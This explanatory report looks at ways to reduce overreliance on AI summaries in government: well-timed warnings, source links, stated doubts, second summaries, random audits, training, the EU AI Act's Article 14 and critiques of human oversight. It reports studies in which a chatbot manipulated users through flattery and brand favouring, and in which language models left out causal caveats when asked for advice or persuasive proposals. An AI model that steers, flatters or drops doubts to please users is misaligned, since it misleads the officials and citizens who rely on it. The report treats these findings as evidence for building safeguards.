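The timing of a warning may matter more than its wording. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation. Participants without warnings followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings that appeared at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to each warning, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others. A briefing before the task had no significant effect.

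The study had only about 30 people per group, so it can't show that the writing did harm, but it suggests that a short, well-timed warning may be enough. A permanent label such as "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to work as well, because people stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly. A ministry would do better to flag the one figure in a briefing that the tool couldn't find in the source.

### Source links and explanations

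A source link takes the reader from a claim in a summary to the passage it came from. Its main benefit is speed. Suppose a summary contains 50 claims. If finding the source passage for each one in a long file takes five minutes, checking them all takes over four hours. If links cut that to 30 seconds per claim, the total is 25 minutes.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit, which is a reason to make checking easier. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explanations in that paper's five experiments with 731 people reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. The recruitment experiment also offers some support, since people who opened more of the detailed pages chose better applicants (the correlation was 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the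 second). However, careful people may simply be more likely to do both.

Links can still mislead because they make a summary look well supported even if nobody clicks them, and a linked passage may support only a weaker claim. Links also can't show what the summary left out, because they are attached only to claims it includes.

Explanations of how an AI reached its advice have worked less well. In a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti conclude that such explanations often make a system more acceptable to users without making decisions more accurate. In a study of 92 radiologists, heatmaps that highlighted suspicious areas helped when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong. Complex explanations added to the mental load in one experiment, and very simple ones misled clinicians in another. The review doesn't calculate an average effect, and only three of its studies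 concern public administration. It gives good reason not to rely on explanations, but it doesn't prove that they never help.

### Stated doubt and dissent

A briefing can also include a statement of its weak points. This takes perhaps three lines on a page, but each doubt has to stay next to the claim it qualifies. The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq included dissents from some agencies, but the related white paper omitted them, so they were little help to its readers.

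A confidence figure alone may not be enough to improve decisions. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low did not do measurably better than people who saw only an explanation.

Language models also tend to leave out doubts when someone asks them for advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, a working paper from June 2026 by Hiroshi Okumura, tested four models on six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data couldn't show that one caused the other. In one, companies that adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs, but they may have differed from other companies in size and industry. Each model answered each scenario ten times as an academic question and ten times as a request for management advice, for 480 answers. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause.

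| Model | Cautious, academic question | Cautious, request for advice | Cautious after a follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The last column comes from a second run, in which Okumura added one sentence after the advice: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

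The wording of the request greatly affected how cautious the answers were. In one scenario, the request was about how the company should judge whether to adopt AI, and 34 of 40 answers were cautious. In the other five, the request was for something like a proposal or a persuasive explanation, and only one of 200 answers was cautious. An aide who asks a chatbot "how do I present the case for this scheme?" may therefore get a much more confident answer than one who asks "how should we judge this scheme?"

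The experiment probably exaggerates the contrast. The academic question included an instruction to examine causal relationships, which pointed the models towards the problem. In every scenario the right answer was to question the causal claim, so the test can't show whether the follow-up would also lead models to criticise good evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, including its own, though Okumura agreed with 90% of its scores in a sample of 50. The questions were in Japanese and none concerned government policy. Still, adding the follow-up to a ministry's template would take seconds, and an unfounded objection would usually take only a few minutes to dismiss.

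### Second summaries and shared errors

An office can also have a second model summarise the same file, then compare the two summaries. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each summary misses 10 of 100 important points. If the omissions are unrelated, only about one point will be missing from both summaries. But if the second model misses six of the ten points that the first one missed, comparing the summaries will not reveal those six.

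Okumura proposed separating the model that writes advice from one that audits its causal claims, but did not test this. In four of the study's six scenarios, all 160 answers to requests for advice lacked caution, even though the four models came from three different companies. An official who asked all four models for advice might have taken their agreement as confirmation. Yet the same models found the problem when asked to look for it. Giving the auditing model a different task may therefore matter more than buying it from a different company.

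Different models can also make the same errors, and changing the question will not fix them. The models learn from much of the same text, and many give less weight to the middle of a long document. If a scanned table is unreadable, every model will have trouble with it.

Disagreement between summaries is more useful than agreement because it shows a person where to look. Someone then has to open the source, as the AI agent did in the test with share-price forecasts, because comparing the two summaries would show only that at least one of them was incomplete or wrong.

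### Random audits

In a random audit, someone picks claims from AI summaries by lot and checks them against the sources. If a share *e* of the claims is wrong, the chance that a check of *n* claims finds at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If 4% of the claims in an AI analysis are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has about a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) of finding at least one error. At three minutes a claim, this takes an hour. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check 74 claims, which would take almost four hours.

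The formula assumes that the claims come from a large pool. For a single summary with 50 claims, two of them wrong, checking 20 at random has a 64% chance of finding an error. But a person can see which claims a decision depends on, so for a single important decision, the reader should check those first instead of choosing claims at random.

Random audits are better for judging a tool. If 4% of claims were wrong, an office that checked 20 random claims a week from all its summaries would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error within four weeks. It would also learn which kinds of document lead to errors. But finding no errors in 20 claims is consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

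To find omissions, the auditor has to pick passages from the source at random and ask whether the summary should have included them. This takes longer than checking the summary's claims and depends more on judgment.

### Training

Training is done in advance, so it doesn't take time away from urgent decisions. The strongest evidence is for training in the subject itself. Romeo and Conti report that in a study of 210 nurses and doctors, those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong AI advice about wounds. But expertise doesn't fully protect people from being misled by AI. When an AI gave 27 radiologists wrong scores for mammograms, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

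Training in how AI fails has less direct support, and the West Point results don't show whether it works. Kupfer and colleagues note that experiencing a system's errors can change behaviour more than hearing about them, and suggest planting errors and pointing out the ones people miss. Governments should do this only in practice files, because a false figure planted in a real briefing could reach a minister.

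Such drills could also make people too suspicious. In another experiment in the review, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors with it but underestimated what it could do. A good drill would therefore include plenty of correct advice and measure how often trainees reject it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these checks a legal duty. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who oversee a system must be able to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) says the Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and that it names no other.

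The article covers only high-risk systems, which the European Commission has estimated at 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. They include systems used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The article would probably cover a tool that scores asylum claims, but not a chatbot that summarises a pensions bill for a minister.

Under the original act, Article 14 was to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as asylum and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The 2026 date still holds unless the postponement has become law.

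Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between who has the duty concerning automation bias and where the bias occurs. The system's provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias occurs in the office that uses the system, where workload and deadlines encourage it. That office's duty is to assign competent people to oversee the system. The rule on automation bias is also hard to enforce, because showing that an official relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

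Raising awareness may also not be what improves decisions. In the chatbot experiment, well-timed warnings led people to follow fewer steered recommendations without making them significantly more aware of the steering. In the recruitment experiment, the error warning made people more aware of possible errors and more inclined to check, but did not improve their choices. A provider could therefore meet the awareness duty with a training video and a label without changing decisions.

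### Green's criticism of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overriding only those. He also argues that the policies let an agency defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

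Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

The experiments support much of the first objection. Even with cognitive forcing, people in the meal study followed wrong advice about half the time, and telling recruiters about their legal duty to check had no measurable effect. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal illustrates the second objection, since families still suffered even though officials reviewed the algorithm's flags by hand.

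One reply is that imperfect oversight can still be worth having. If reviewers catch a quarter of the claims a system wrongly refuses, those claimants get their benefits. But reviewers also overturn correct decisions, so an agency has to count both the errors they fix and the errors they introduce, which is close to the evidence Green wants. Another reply is that citizens need a person who can hear an appeal and answer for the result, even if that person is no more accurate than the machine. This is a good reason to keep a human involved, but it doesn't make the system safe.

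Laux and Ruschemeier would keep the legal duty but improve it by making the technical standards under the act refer to the latest research on automation bias and by holding both providers and users accountable. This would help more with tools that score individuals, where an agency can measure errors, than with policy advice, which often has no agreed right answer. Green's alternative of not using the system is also harder to apply to policy advice, because a minister can open a chatbot without asking anyone.

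### Which checks survive overload

Suppose an adviser has to deal with 20 AI briefings in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. The times in the table are rough guesses, meant only to show how quickly the time spent on checks adds up.

| Check | Time | Who spends it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down a judgment or questions first | 5 minutes a briefing | The adviser |
| Opening the links for the main claims | 4 minutes a briefing | The adviser |
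| Reading the model's answer to a critical follow-up | 1 minute a briefing | The adviser |
| Comparing a second summary with the first | 10 minutes a briefing | The adviser or an aide |
| Auditing 20 random claims | 1 hour a week | Someone outside the office |
| Practice with planted errors | 1 day a year | Everyone, outside busy periods |

Doing the first four checks for every briefing would take the adviser six hours and 40 minutes, leaving four minutes per briefing to read it and decide. In practice the adviser would skip the checks or treat them as a formality, for example by typing "agree" in the box for a first judgment. Making such a box compulsory would create records of checks that nobody had really done.

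Of the four checks, the critical follow-up is the most likely to stay in use, because software can send the question automatically and the answer is short. Checking links can also stay in use if the adviser opens only those behind the two or three claims that would change the decision. First judgments and second summaries make more sense for a few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as closing a hospital.

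Audits and training depend least on the adviser's attention, so they should remain the most reliable checks on a busy day. They are also easy to cut from a budget, since no vote or deadline depends on them. A parliament could make cuts harder by requiring each ministry to publish how many claims it audited and how many were wrong.
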